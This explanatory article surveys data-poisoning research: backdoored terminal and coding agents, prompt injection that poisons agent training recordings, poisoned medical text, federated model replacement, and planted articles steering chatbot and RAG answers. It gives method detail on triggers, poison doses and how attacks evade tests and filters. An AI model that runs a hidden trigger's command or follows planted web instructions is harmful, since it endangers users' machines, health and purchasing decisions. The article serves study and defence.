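Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which were poison. In post-training, the models first learned to imitate about 150,000 example answers, many of them terminal commands. They then trained on 9,369 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair safer than the other, and finally practised 200 terminal tasks that software could check. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for each combination of size, trigger and kind of poison.

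To test the finished agents, they wrote about 1,000 new requests for each trigger and sampled 32 answers to each request. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one answer contained the attacker's command. The percentage of all answers that contained it is in brackets.

| Poison | Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | File path | 13.1 (0.7) | 51.9 (10.9) | 92.7 (50.9) |
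| Prose | Rare string | 2.1 (0.1) | 4.0 (0.4) | 10.5 (1.8) |
| Dialogues | File path | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.0) | 3.2 (0.1) |
| Dialogues | Rare string | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The prose worked much better than the dialogues, so a filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss the more effective poison. The prose worked about equally well on file paths from the poison and on paths that were new to the model.

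Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they gave exactly the right terminal command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, and neither did the poisoned agents on 300 everyday terminal requests that lacked a trigger.

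Testing the model before post-training might not have helped either. With prose and the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 2.9% of requests after pretraining, but for 55.9% after the first stage of post-training. The rate probably rose because the developer's own clean data taught the model to answer in the agent's format, which it had not yet learned to do.

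The two triggers were tested on different kinds of request, which may explain some of the gap between them in the table. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had deliberately excluded downloads and installations. The paper also reports no test of the poisoned agents on the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on the name.

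### What 32 attempts hide

On a single attempt, the agent produces the attacker's command about half the time. The 92.7% figure allows for repeated attempts, which Hu and colleagues justify by noting that an agent encounters the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success.

But 32 attempts at one request are not the same as one attempt at each of 32 requests. If every answer had the same independent chance $p$ of containing the command, the chance of at least one success would be

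$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

For the rare string at the largest size, $p$ is 0.018, which gives 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so a small number of requests must have set off the backdoor repeatedly while most never did. An attacker who could get the rare string into 32 different, randomly chosen tasks would succeed more than 10.5% of the time. A user who makes one request faces a much smaller risk.

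The averages also hide large differences between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and the file-path trigger, success within 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in their random seeds.

### How much text it took

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of prose poison, with one run each. The lowest rate in their main comparison was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably made models output gibberish in the 250-document study. With the rare string and the largest model, the agent produced the command in 0.07% of single answers, and within 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests. Separate runs with 250 documents, each much shorter than those in the earlier study, produced no successes at any model size.

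The 92.7% result used 100 million tokens of poison, or roughly half a million documents. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would need to post about 13 million comments, each about four times as long as the ones in that estimate. A much smaller campaign might work, because the paper reports no tests of the file-path trigger on the largest model at doses between 250 documents and the full amount. It is also unknown whether a larger corpus would require more poisoned documents.

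### Why size might help this attack

The attack's success rate rose with model size, whereas the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' study faded as models got larger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But if that were the only factor, we would expect larger models to keep the planted preferences too.

Their explanation for why prose worked may be more useful. Dialogues teach the model a way of replying, which later dialogues can overwrite, while prose gives it a belief about what a situation calls for, which training on ordinary terminal tasks never contradicts. This explanation can't be complete, though, because the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted without chat labels also faded.

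The variety of the poisoned texts could also matter. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so at the highest dose their largest model was trained on each text about 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents, and a model may learn a rule more durably from varied examples. Neither group tested the other's poison, so these explanations remain guesses.

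The trend with model size may be less regular than it appears in the table. When Hu and colleagues used 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent reached 20.8% within 32 attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter agent reached only 0.8%. The larger model had 2.5 times as much training text to dilute the poison, and each result came from a single run, but the results still make it risky to extrapolate to commercial models.

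### Poisoned coding assistants

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data needs far fewer examples, and one who publishes a finished model controls the whole process. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) took the second approach, fine-tuning open coding models to write insecure code whenever the programmer's existing code followed a particular formatting style. As with the file paths, the victim supplies the trigger. The researchers examined 100 popular Python projects and found that 68 enforce a formatting style automatically.

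When the style was present, a poisoned model with 32 billion parameters wrote code with one type of flaw, a failure to check input properly, in up to 95% of cases. Its scores on two standard coding tests fell by less than 6%. Unlike the agent's download command, the flaw becomes part of a program that may go into use months later, and the programmer may well take it for an ordinary mistake.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of agents that browse websites or handle customer requests, giving them a hidden behaviour of sending private information to an outside server. In the customer-service setting, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones had no effect and 80 worked only 1% of the time, but 100 worked 97% of the time. A developer who tested a smaller sample of the data could easily conclude that it was safe.

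They also showed how an outsider could poison such data without editing the dataset directly. Developers often have a strong model browse the web and then train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. An attacker can put a prompt injection on a web page that the strong model visits. If the model follows it, the recording becomes a poisoned training example. In the web-browsing test, the cheaper model followed the same hidden instructions 41% of the time before training on these recordings and 92% afterwards.

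Poisoned code often enters training data through public repositories. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, a 2025 paper, describes attackers contributing to popular projects, or uploading their own and making them look popular so that developers collect them.

### A trigger that appears nowhere in the data

An investigator who searches the training data for the trigger after an incident may not find it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training text.

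Training adjusts a model's parameters in a direction, the gradient, that reduces its error on each example. The researchers looked for a different text that would push the parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret pair. With $s$ for the secret pair, $x$ for the poison text, $L$ for the loss and $\theta$ for the parameters, they searched for

$$\max_{x} \; \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta} L(s),\ \nabla_{\theta} L(x)\big)$$

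The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical. Training on enough such texts moves a model towards the association, even though the association never appears in the training data.

Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, ranked the secret responses among its most likely continuations so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about $10^{-55}$. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use, and this result is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the poison. It doesn't show that the model would reliably give the secret responses.

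The method is also hard to use as an attack. The attacker must know how the target model splits text into tokens. The poison also looks like gibberish, and a standard quality filter rejected all of it. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the association survives post-training.

Two earlier papers used the same basic idea. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) made models react to a phrase by training them on poisoned examples that shared no words with it. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) poisoned code-suggestion models without putting the complete malicious code in the training data.

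### Responsibility for an inherited backdoor

Suppose a company downloads a pretrained model, turns it into an agent using data it has carefully checked, and sells the agent. A backdoor from the pretraining corpus then causes the agent to run a command on a customer's machine. The company did not plant the poisoned text. It also could not have filtered the text out, because another developer assembled the corpus and may never have released it.

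The company can't assume that its own training on clean data will remove a backdoor. According to a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors that come from poisoned data. But when Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time, though they had planted these backdoors with very high poison rates, 25% and 50%. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning on an unrelated task reduced another backdoor's success rate to about 40%, and the model was almost as accurate as a clean one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence.

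Investigating the incident would also be difficult. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts from malicious code written by an assistant, searches the fine-tuning data for similar code, and has a language model judge the closest matches. With 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, the tool missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and cost 33 cents per incident. But it relies on the pretrained model being clean and the investigator having the poisoned data. If the backdoor was inherited from the pretrained model, the company would be searching its own clean files. The developer of the original model may have the poisoned files but never hear about the incident.

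Signed records of a model's origin would help establish who supplied it, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, points out that such records do not by themselves show that the model behaves safely. A valid signature on a backdoored model proves only that nobody changed it after its developer signed it.

The company would be in compliance with a law that held it responsible only for the quality of its own training data. Regulators could instead require the original developer to keep its corpus and search it when a customer reports an incident, though the search would be poor at finding poison that doesn't contain the trigger. The developer may also have been deceived by an anonymous author on the web, in which case finding the poison would not settle who should pay for the damage.

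The company does control what its agent is allowed to do. Hu and colleagues tested no defences, but they recommend isolating agents from the rest of the machine, restricting their permissions, and checking risky commands before they run. Automated checking is not enough on its own. When Boisvert and colleagues had two safety models inspect their web agent's inputs and actions, the attack still succeeded at least 84% of the time. A fixed rule against running scripts from unapproved addresses would stop the command in Hu and colleagues' study, whatever the trigger. But it would also block some legitimate software installers. If the company let users approve exceptions, a user who approves dozens of commands a day might approve the attacker's too.

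## False medical text and shared hospital training

Medical chatbots give advice in ordinary language, so a fixed rule can't block bad advice the way it can block a software agent from running a script from an unapproved address. A chatbot can give false advice about a vaccine without any trigger, and a patient who follows it may be hurt before anyone checks it. Hospitals also train models on patient records, which privacy law makes hard for outsiders to inspect.

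### Two thousand false articles

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested whether false articles in the training data make a language model's medical answers more harmful. They used The Pile, a public collection of training text that combines vetted sources, such as the medical research database PubMed, with pages copied from the web. They picked 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications and counted how often each came up. The average topic came up well over 200,000 times, according to Ars Technica's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* (2025), and about a quarter of all mentions were in unvetted sources.

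The researchers had a language model write the false articles, and it produced 150,000 in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. They put some of these into The Pile in place of real text and trained new models on the result. Clinicians judged whether the models' answers could cause harm, without knowing which model had written each one.

The first tests replaced at least 0.5% of the text on the chosen topics, which would take an attacker a lot of work. The researchers then focused on vaccines and used less misinformation. When misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, more than 10% of answers contained wrong information. At 0.001%, more than 7% were harmful, so the researchers never found a harmless amount. In a run with 100 billion training tokens, 0.001% was a million tokens, or 2,000 articles, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. The increase shows the poisoning's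 effect better than the share of harmful answers does, because the web already contains plenty of medical misinformation and a model trained on the unaltered Pile would repeat some of it.

The researchers poisoned only models they had trained themselves, although a summary by NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior researcher works, names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets. They estimated that the same attack on the largest version of LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, costing under $100 to generate.

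That estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data. If a fixed number of articles were enough, as in the 250-document study, the attack would be even cheaper. But a fixed number may not be enough for false claims about vaccines because, unlike a made-up trigger, they contradict a great deal of accurate writing in the training data.

The $100 also covers only writing the articles, not getting them into the training data. Alber and colleagues put theirs there directly. According to NYU Langone, one way to get an article to a crawler is to hide it in a web page's code, where visitors don't see it.

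### Why the exams missed it

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Such benchmarks consist largely of exam questions from all areas of medicine, so a model that has learned falsehoods about vaccines can still answer questions about kidneys correctly, and its average score hardly changes. TechSpot reports that neither careful prompting nor later instruction tuning repaired the poisoned models.

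Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured this more precisely by training pairs of models on texts that were identical except for certain facts. For example, they trained one model on text that gave Berlin as the capital of France and the other on text that gave Paris. On a general test of 14,042 questions, a model with 9 billion parameters trained on false capitals scored 0.31 percentage points below the one trained on true capitals, a difference that could easily be chance. With false facts about the spleen, the gap was 0.21 points. Both models in each pair scored between 4 and 8 points below the original model because further training made them forget things, so a developer could not have detected the poison from that drop.

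Asking the model directly about the fact in question is a better test, but it is still unreliable. Tian and Rizoiu also had their models play a guessing game. The model answered seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. At the highest dose, eight poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly, but their answers in the game led to the false capital's card in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds.

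The opposite also happened at half that dose. The smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so it would have passed a direct test on those. But the same 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 rounds in which poisoning changed a correct pick into the false one. When two models trained on true facts were compared, the equivalent change appeared in only 3 rounds on average. If medical models behave the same way, one could state a drug's maximum dose correctly and still recommend too much of it to a patient. This is only an analogy, because the game involves no clinical decisions.

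### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Because testing the model in advance missed the poison, Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer as the model produces it. Their filter uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes".

The filter first breaks an answer into statements of this form. It then matches the terms in each statement to concepts in the graph, so that a drug's brand name and chemical name are treated as the same concept. Finally, it checks whether the graph contains the stated relation between the two concepts. If an answer includes the claim that metformin treats measles, the filter finds no such relation and flags the statement as possible misinformation. The filter can be used without knowing what the attacker planted, and NYU Langone notes that it runs on ordinary consumer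 hardware.

In a test on 1,000 passages, described in Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025), the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. This share is called recall, $R$. The study also gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines recall with precision, $P$, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful. Solving for precision gives

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{2 \times 0.919 - 0.857} \approx 0.80$$

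One flag in five was therefore a false alarm. That share could be much higher in practice, because most answers from a working chatbot are harmless. If half of the test passages were harmful, the filter must have flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if a hospital's chatbot gave 10 harmful answers in every 1,000, the filter would catch nine of them and also flag more than 200 harmless answers. Staff who have to review every flagged answer may soon stop reading them carefully.

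Some harmful advice would also get through because every relation in it is true. A drug may treat a disease and still be wrong for a patient who is allergic to it, and an answer can do harm by leaving out a warning. But a correct new finding looks like misinformation until someone adds it to the graph.

FAITH, a similar system, handles gaps in the graph differently. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, use a graph of 3.4 million concepts and look for the shortest chain of relations between the two terms in a claim. They score the chain partly by whether its relations mean the same as the claim, because length alone can't distinguish "indication" from "contraindication", which both link a drug directly to a disease. If a term isn't in the graph, FAITH labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the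 score. This avoids many false alarms, but an attacker could invent a drug or syndrome and FAITH would not score claims about it. FAITH also uses a commercial language model, GPT-4o, to extract the claims, so its results depend on that model being sound.

### Wrong doses of warfarin

Poisoning can also distort a model that predicts a number. Warfarin, a blood thinner, has a narrow safe range because too little lets clots form and too much causes bleeding. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) used data from real patients to poison models that predict a patient's weekly dose from details such as age, genes and other medicines.

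The models were linear regressions, which add up a patient's characteristics $x$ with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Training chooses the weights and the constant to make the average squared error as small as possible, usually with a small penalty on large weights:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w \cdot x_i + b - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the dose that patient $i$ actually took. Because the errors are squared, an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so a few invented patients with extreme doses can shift the predictions for everyone. The attacker starts with false records, then repeatedly adjusts their characteristics and doses in whichever direction makes the retrained model worse.

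When false records made up 20% of the training data, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for one in ten. For someone on the median dose of 30 milligrams a week, a 139% increase would raise it to about 72. When false records made up 8% of the data, the change was at least 75% for half of the patients. The training sets had fewer than 500 real patients, so 8% is only about 40 invented ones.

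Jagielski and colleagues also designed a defence called TRIM. It fits the model, sets aside the records with the largest prediction errors, fits again on the rest, and repeats. TRIM kept the error within 1% of a clean model's, whereas some older methods for handling outliers did worse than no defence. A later paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), found that a 2% poison rate was enough to give more patients an unacceptable dose, and that a version of TRIM greatly reduced the number of patients affected. However, real patients with unusual genes may also be hard to predict, so a defence of this kind could discard the records that such patients depend on.

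The warfarin study was a laboratory experiment in which no patient received a wrong dose, although Hershkovitz lists it among "real-world" cases of poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues tested only general damage to the model's predictions, which a hospital could notice by comparing the predictions with doses that had worked for its own past patients. The same method could in principle be used to target carriers of one gene variant, and that attack would be harder to spot.

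### How one hospital can replace a shared model

The warfarin attacker adds records to a single dataset, which its owner can search. Hospitals that want to train a model together often can't pool their records in a single dataset, because the law or their own policies forbid it. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without moving the records. A central server sends the current model to every hospital, each hospital trains it briefly on its own patients' records, and each sends back only the change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model, and starts another round.

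With $n$ participants, write $\theta_t$ for the shared model's parameters in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from participant $k$, and $\eta$ for the server's step size. The next model is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k$$

A dishonest participant doesn't have to send the update that its training produced. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single participant can replace the entire shared model with one of its own, $\theta^{*}$, which does the normal task equally well but contains a backdoor. The attacker multiplies the difference between the two models by enough to cancel out the averaging:

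$$\Delta_1 = \frac{n}{\eta}\left(\theta^{*} - \theta_t\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta^{*} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=2}^{n}\Delta_k$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and mostly cancel out, so the new shared model is almost exactly $\theta^{*}$. In a group of 50 hospitals with $\eta = 1$, the attacker only has to send an update 50 times as large as the change it wants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated the attack on small photographs and on next-word prediction in Reddit posts, not on medical data.

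An update that large is easy to spot, and the server can shrink any update above a set size. But updates can reveal information about the patients whose data produced them, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the hospitals' updates. The server then can't tell which hospital sent the oversized one.

The backdoor may also keep working after the attackers stop taking part in training. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes an attack called Chameleon that has this effect.

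### Are real systems this easy to poison?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that research had greatly exaggerated the danger. Researchers commonly assumed that an attacker controlled up to 25% of the participants. For Google's phone keyboard, which learns from users in this way and has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The paper's four authors, two of whom work at Google, consider it realistic for an attacker to corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or to break into at most 0.01% and send false updates directly.

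They tested both attacks on simulated networks of thousands of devices, where the server took a plain average with no defence. The table gives the shared model's accuracy in percent:

| Task | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

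False data has little effect here, but false updates still lowered accuracy by up to ten points with only one device in ten thousand compromised. Simple defences such as limiting the size of updates prevented most of the damage. With these defences, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of devices were compromised.

Hospitals belong to a different category, in which up to about a hundred organisations take part in every round. Here, false data had no effect even on a plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not consider false updates a major risk in this setting, because the participants sign contracts and have professionals maintaining their software. That argument is reasonable, but it is based on how hospitals behave rather than on a test result. One compromised hospital in a group of 50 is 2% of the participants, 20 times the share they consider realistic for phones.

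The paper also covers only attempts to lower a model's overall accuracy. The attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues doesn't lower it, so both papers can be right. A hospital group that limits the size of updates has a good defence against this kind of sabotage, but the results give much less reason to think the limit would stop a backdoor that makes the model miss one rare cancer.

### Threats that nobody has observed

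In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 security studies to work out how such attacks might reach patients. They conclude that an attack can succeed with 100 to 500 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. If each of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 images and a technician at one of them adds 250 false ones, the false images make up 0.025% of the combined data but more than 1% of that hospital's own. The hospital therefore has a better chance of finding them than anyone checking the combined data.

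Most of the image studies behind the 100–500 figure were laboratory experiments on everyday photographs. Abtahi and colleagues built eight hypothetical attack scenarios on these studies, and they rate their confidence in each as medium or low. In one of the low-confidence scenarios, an attacker targets a hospital's diagnostic model without hacking any system, by paying 200 to 500 people to attend real clinic appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms. Software that writes up consultations enters their stories into the medical record, and the hospital later trains the model on those records.

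Such a record could do harm even before any training. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a test of nine language models with more than a million prompts. The models sometimes repeated false medical claims that the researchers had put into realistic hospital notes.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest detecting poisoning by running several models side by side, including older versions and competing products, and having clinicians review the cases where the models disagree. An older version trained before the attack would not have the backdoor. Nobody has validated the scheme or worked out what it would cost, and it would fail if all the models had learned from the same poisoned records.

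### What device regulators ask

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. The draft lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats that manufacturers should consider. Like all FDA guidance, it is not legally binding. The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation legally requires manufacturers of medical software to manage information-security risks, but it doesn't mention poisoning. The EU's AI Act does mention poisoning, in the cybersecurity requirements it adds for devices that count as high-risk AI.

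Abtahi and colleagues found that regulators rarely require manufacturers to test whether a medical model can withstand a deliberate attack. Clinical evaluations usually measure accuracy on ordinary patients, and a backdoor leaves that accuracy unchanged. The FDA's draft asks for results broken down by patient group, which could expose an attack that makes a scanner miss tumours in older women, for example. But unequal accuracy is a familiar problem in medical AI, and an investigator would probably suspect unrepresentative data before sabotage.

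Approval also comes too early to catch some attacks. The FDA lets manufacturers get certain future updates approved in advance, so they can retrain a model on new data without a fresh review. An insider who added false scans to that data after approval would affect a device that was clean when the FDA examined it.

### Keeping evidence without keeping patients' data

An investigator who suspects poisoning would want the exact records the model learned from, a log of who entered them, and permission to compare patients across hospitals. But the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires hospitals to collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose, to delete it when they no longer need it, and not to reuse it for unrelated purposes. Abtahi and colleagues argue that these rules and HIPAA, the American health privacy law, make it harder to search for suspicious patterns across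 patients and institutions.

Delay makes this worse, because the harm may become visible only after months or years, as Karolinska Institutet (2026), where Abtahi works, warns. The paper estimates 6 to 12 months for many attacks and more than a year in federated systems. These figures are expert judgement, since there are no known cases to measure. If they are roughly right, a hospital that deletes its training data once the model is finished will often have none left to examine when doubts first arise.

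The conflict is probably less severe than it sounds. Hospitals already have to keep medical records for years to treat people, and the GDPR allows the use of health data to ensure the safety of medical devices where EU or national law provides for it. But the training copy, which shows which records the model was trained on and what they contained at the time, tends to disappear. A hospital could instead keep a cryptographic hash of each record and a log of the training runs that used it, which would involve far less personal data than keeping the copy. The hashes would reveal any later change to a record, but not a scan that a technician had mislabelled from the start, because its hash would still match.

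Federated learning makes the choice harder because secure aggregation is designed to stop anyone from seeing a single hospital's update, and an investigator would need to see individual updates to find the source of a backdoor. Each hospital could store its own updates and hand them over only after an incident. A dishonest hospital could then hand over a harmless substitute, unless it had been required to submit a hash of each update to the server at the same time as the update itself.

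## The Apollo-9 wristband: false articles in AI search answers

Planting false articles for chatbots to find is an established business in China, whereas nobody has yet reported a poisoned hospital model in use. The state broadcaster, CCTV, demonstrated the practice on March 15, 2026, in its annual programme about companies that cheat consumers. The demonstration used a fictitious fitness wristband called the Apollo-9, which supposedly had "quantum entanglement" sensors, a needle-free blood sugar monitor and "black hole-level" battery life.

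To promote the wristband, the programme's team used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, software that anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. (GEO stands for generative engine optimization, or writing content for AI assistants to pick up.) The software used the invented features to write more than ten articles with fictional customers and experts. Xiao Xiangguang (2026) gives the most detailed timeline in *深度丨可信GEO的破局之道*, a Hunan Daily article. A reporter published two of the articles and two hours later asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot described the wristband at length and recommended it. Over the next three days the reporter published eleven more articles, and the wristband moved up in chatbots' rankings. Some chatbots were still recommending it twelve hours after the broadcast.

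Other accounts differ slightly. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, describes two chatbots recommending the wristband within hours of more than a dozen articles being posted. None of the accounts reports how many questions the team asked or how often the wristband did not appear.

The answer to the first question was also easy to manipulate. Hardly anything on the web mentioned an Apollo-9 wristband except the planted articles, so a search for the name could return little else. Getting the wristband into an answer about which wristband to buy is harder, because the web has thousands of pages about real products.

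### What the service costs

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese journalism, reports prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for a three-month GEO subscription. One provider told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in the past year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. Xiao quotes market researchers' estimates of 3 billion and 4.8 billion yuan for the size of the trade in 2026. Both presumably include a lot of honest work.

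Some GEO clients are much larger than a wristband maker. In August 2026, the financial news outlet Caixin Global reported that listed companies now meet GEO firms before publishing their earnings. The firms ask chatbots the questions investors are likely to ask, then plant articles that give the company's version. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the earnings will get that version.

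There are good reasons to doubt such guarantees. Xiao cites an undercover investigation by the business newspaper Yicai, which found staff at one GEO firm putting the same question to chatbots on several phones. Whenever the client's brand came up, they took a screenshot for the client's report, and they ignored the other answers. If a brand appears in only 5% of answers, the chance of getting at least one screenshot in 50 attempts is

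$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

So a firm can nearly always produce evidence of success, even when the service barely works.

### How an assistant builds an answer from search results

An assistant with web search typically works in two steps, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A program called the retriever first picks the few texts that best match the question. The language model then receives the question with those texts and bases its answer on them.

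Many retrievers compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a neural network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a question $q$ and a text $t$, a common score is the dot product

$$s(q, t) = f_Q(q) \cdot f_T(t)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the networks that turn the question and the text into embeddings. The retriever keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores, often five or ten. The score measures how closely a text matches the question, and a false article can match as well as a true one.

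The planted articles do not change the model's parameters, so a model trained on clean data is just as exposed to them. When CCTV's programme came out, Alibaba said that the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model was unaffected. That may well be true, but users can still receive answers based on planted articles. ByteDance went further and said that such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. Caixin Global mistakenly cites the 250-document study as confirmation of the danger, although that study concerned training data.

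Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) quotes Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a government research institute, who compares the practice to giving the model a doctored reference room. Lian would rather not class every such case with the poisoning of training data. The Apollo-9 articles would not count as poisoning under NIST's narrower definition.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of how to plant a false answer this way. They chose questions with a single short answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?", and picked a wrong answer for each. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection that the retriever searches, but can't see the other texts or query the model.

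A planted text works only if the retriever selects it for the target question and the model then gives the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because the text that best matches a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore combined a copy of the question, which helps the retriever find the text, with a short false passage, written by a language model, that supports the wrong answer.

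They tested the parts separately and together. For each of 100 questions, they planted five texts in a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The retriever passed five texts to the model for each question.

| Content of the planted texts | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

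The attack worked about as well on larger collections. It succeeded 99% of the time with 5.2 million texts and 91% with 8.8 million. Across eight language models and all three collections, the success rate was at least 88%. As with the spam filter, the size of the collection hardly matters, because the planted texts compete only with texts relevant to the same question.

The second column of the table also shows that the test favoured the attacker. The five planted texts took nearly all of the five places, so the model rarely received a correct text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question, whereas a shopper might ask about wristbands in many different ways.

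Zou and colleagues tried two defences, paraphrasing and a filter for text with unusual perplexity, but neither was sufficient. The filter had little to detect, since a passage written by a language model reads like ordinary prose.

### Thirteen words on a popular page

A later study, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), removed some of the attacker's advantages. It examined agents that run dozens of searches and write a long report with citations. When the researchers gave three open agents 176 questions on 11 topics, the same pages kept coming up, which suggests that running many searches may not dilute a single false page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content,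 such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page that agents already use instead of writing new articles. The researchers simulated this without changing the real web by altering the search results before they reached the agent. In one example, they invented a restaurant in Austin, Texas, and added a 12-word recommendation for it to the search snippet for a Reddit page. The agent's report then recommended the restaurant and cited Reddit.

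Across the topics, altering one page by as few as 13 words got the planted text to the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the attacker's product. When the agents read whole Reddit threads in which the planted text was at most 4% of the total, 30% to 53% of the reports still mentioned the product. An attacker who only wants a mention on a list of recommendations therefore doesn't need more planted text than honest text, though a question with one correct answer is harder to corrupt.

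The attack succeeded less often on higher-stakes questions. On 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, one altered page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without planting text on the real web, but they found that 12.1% of the citations in Google's reports pointed to pages that users can edit. After news of the study came out, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements recognised that someone was already targeting them and tightened their rules.

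None of the three kinds of defence the researchers tested solved the problem. Blocking all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because a good answer about local restaurants often depends on what residents post. Filters that looked for anomalies in the sources or the finished report did not reliably find the planted text.

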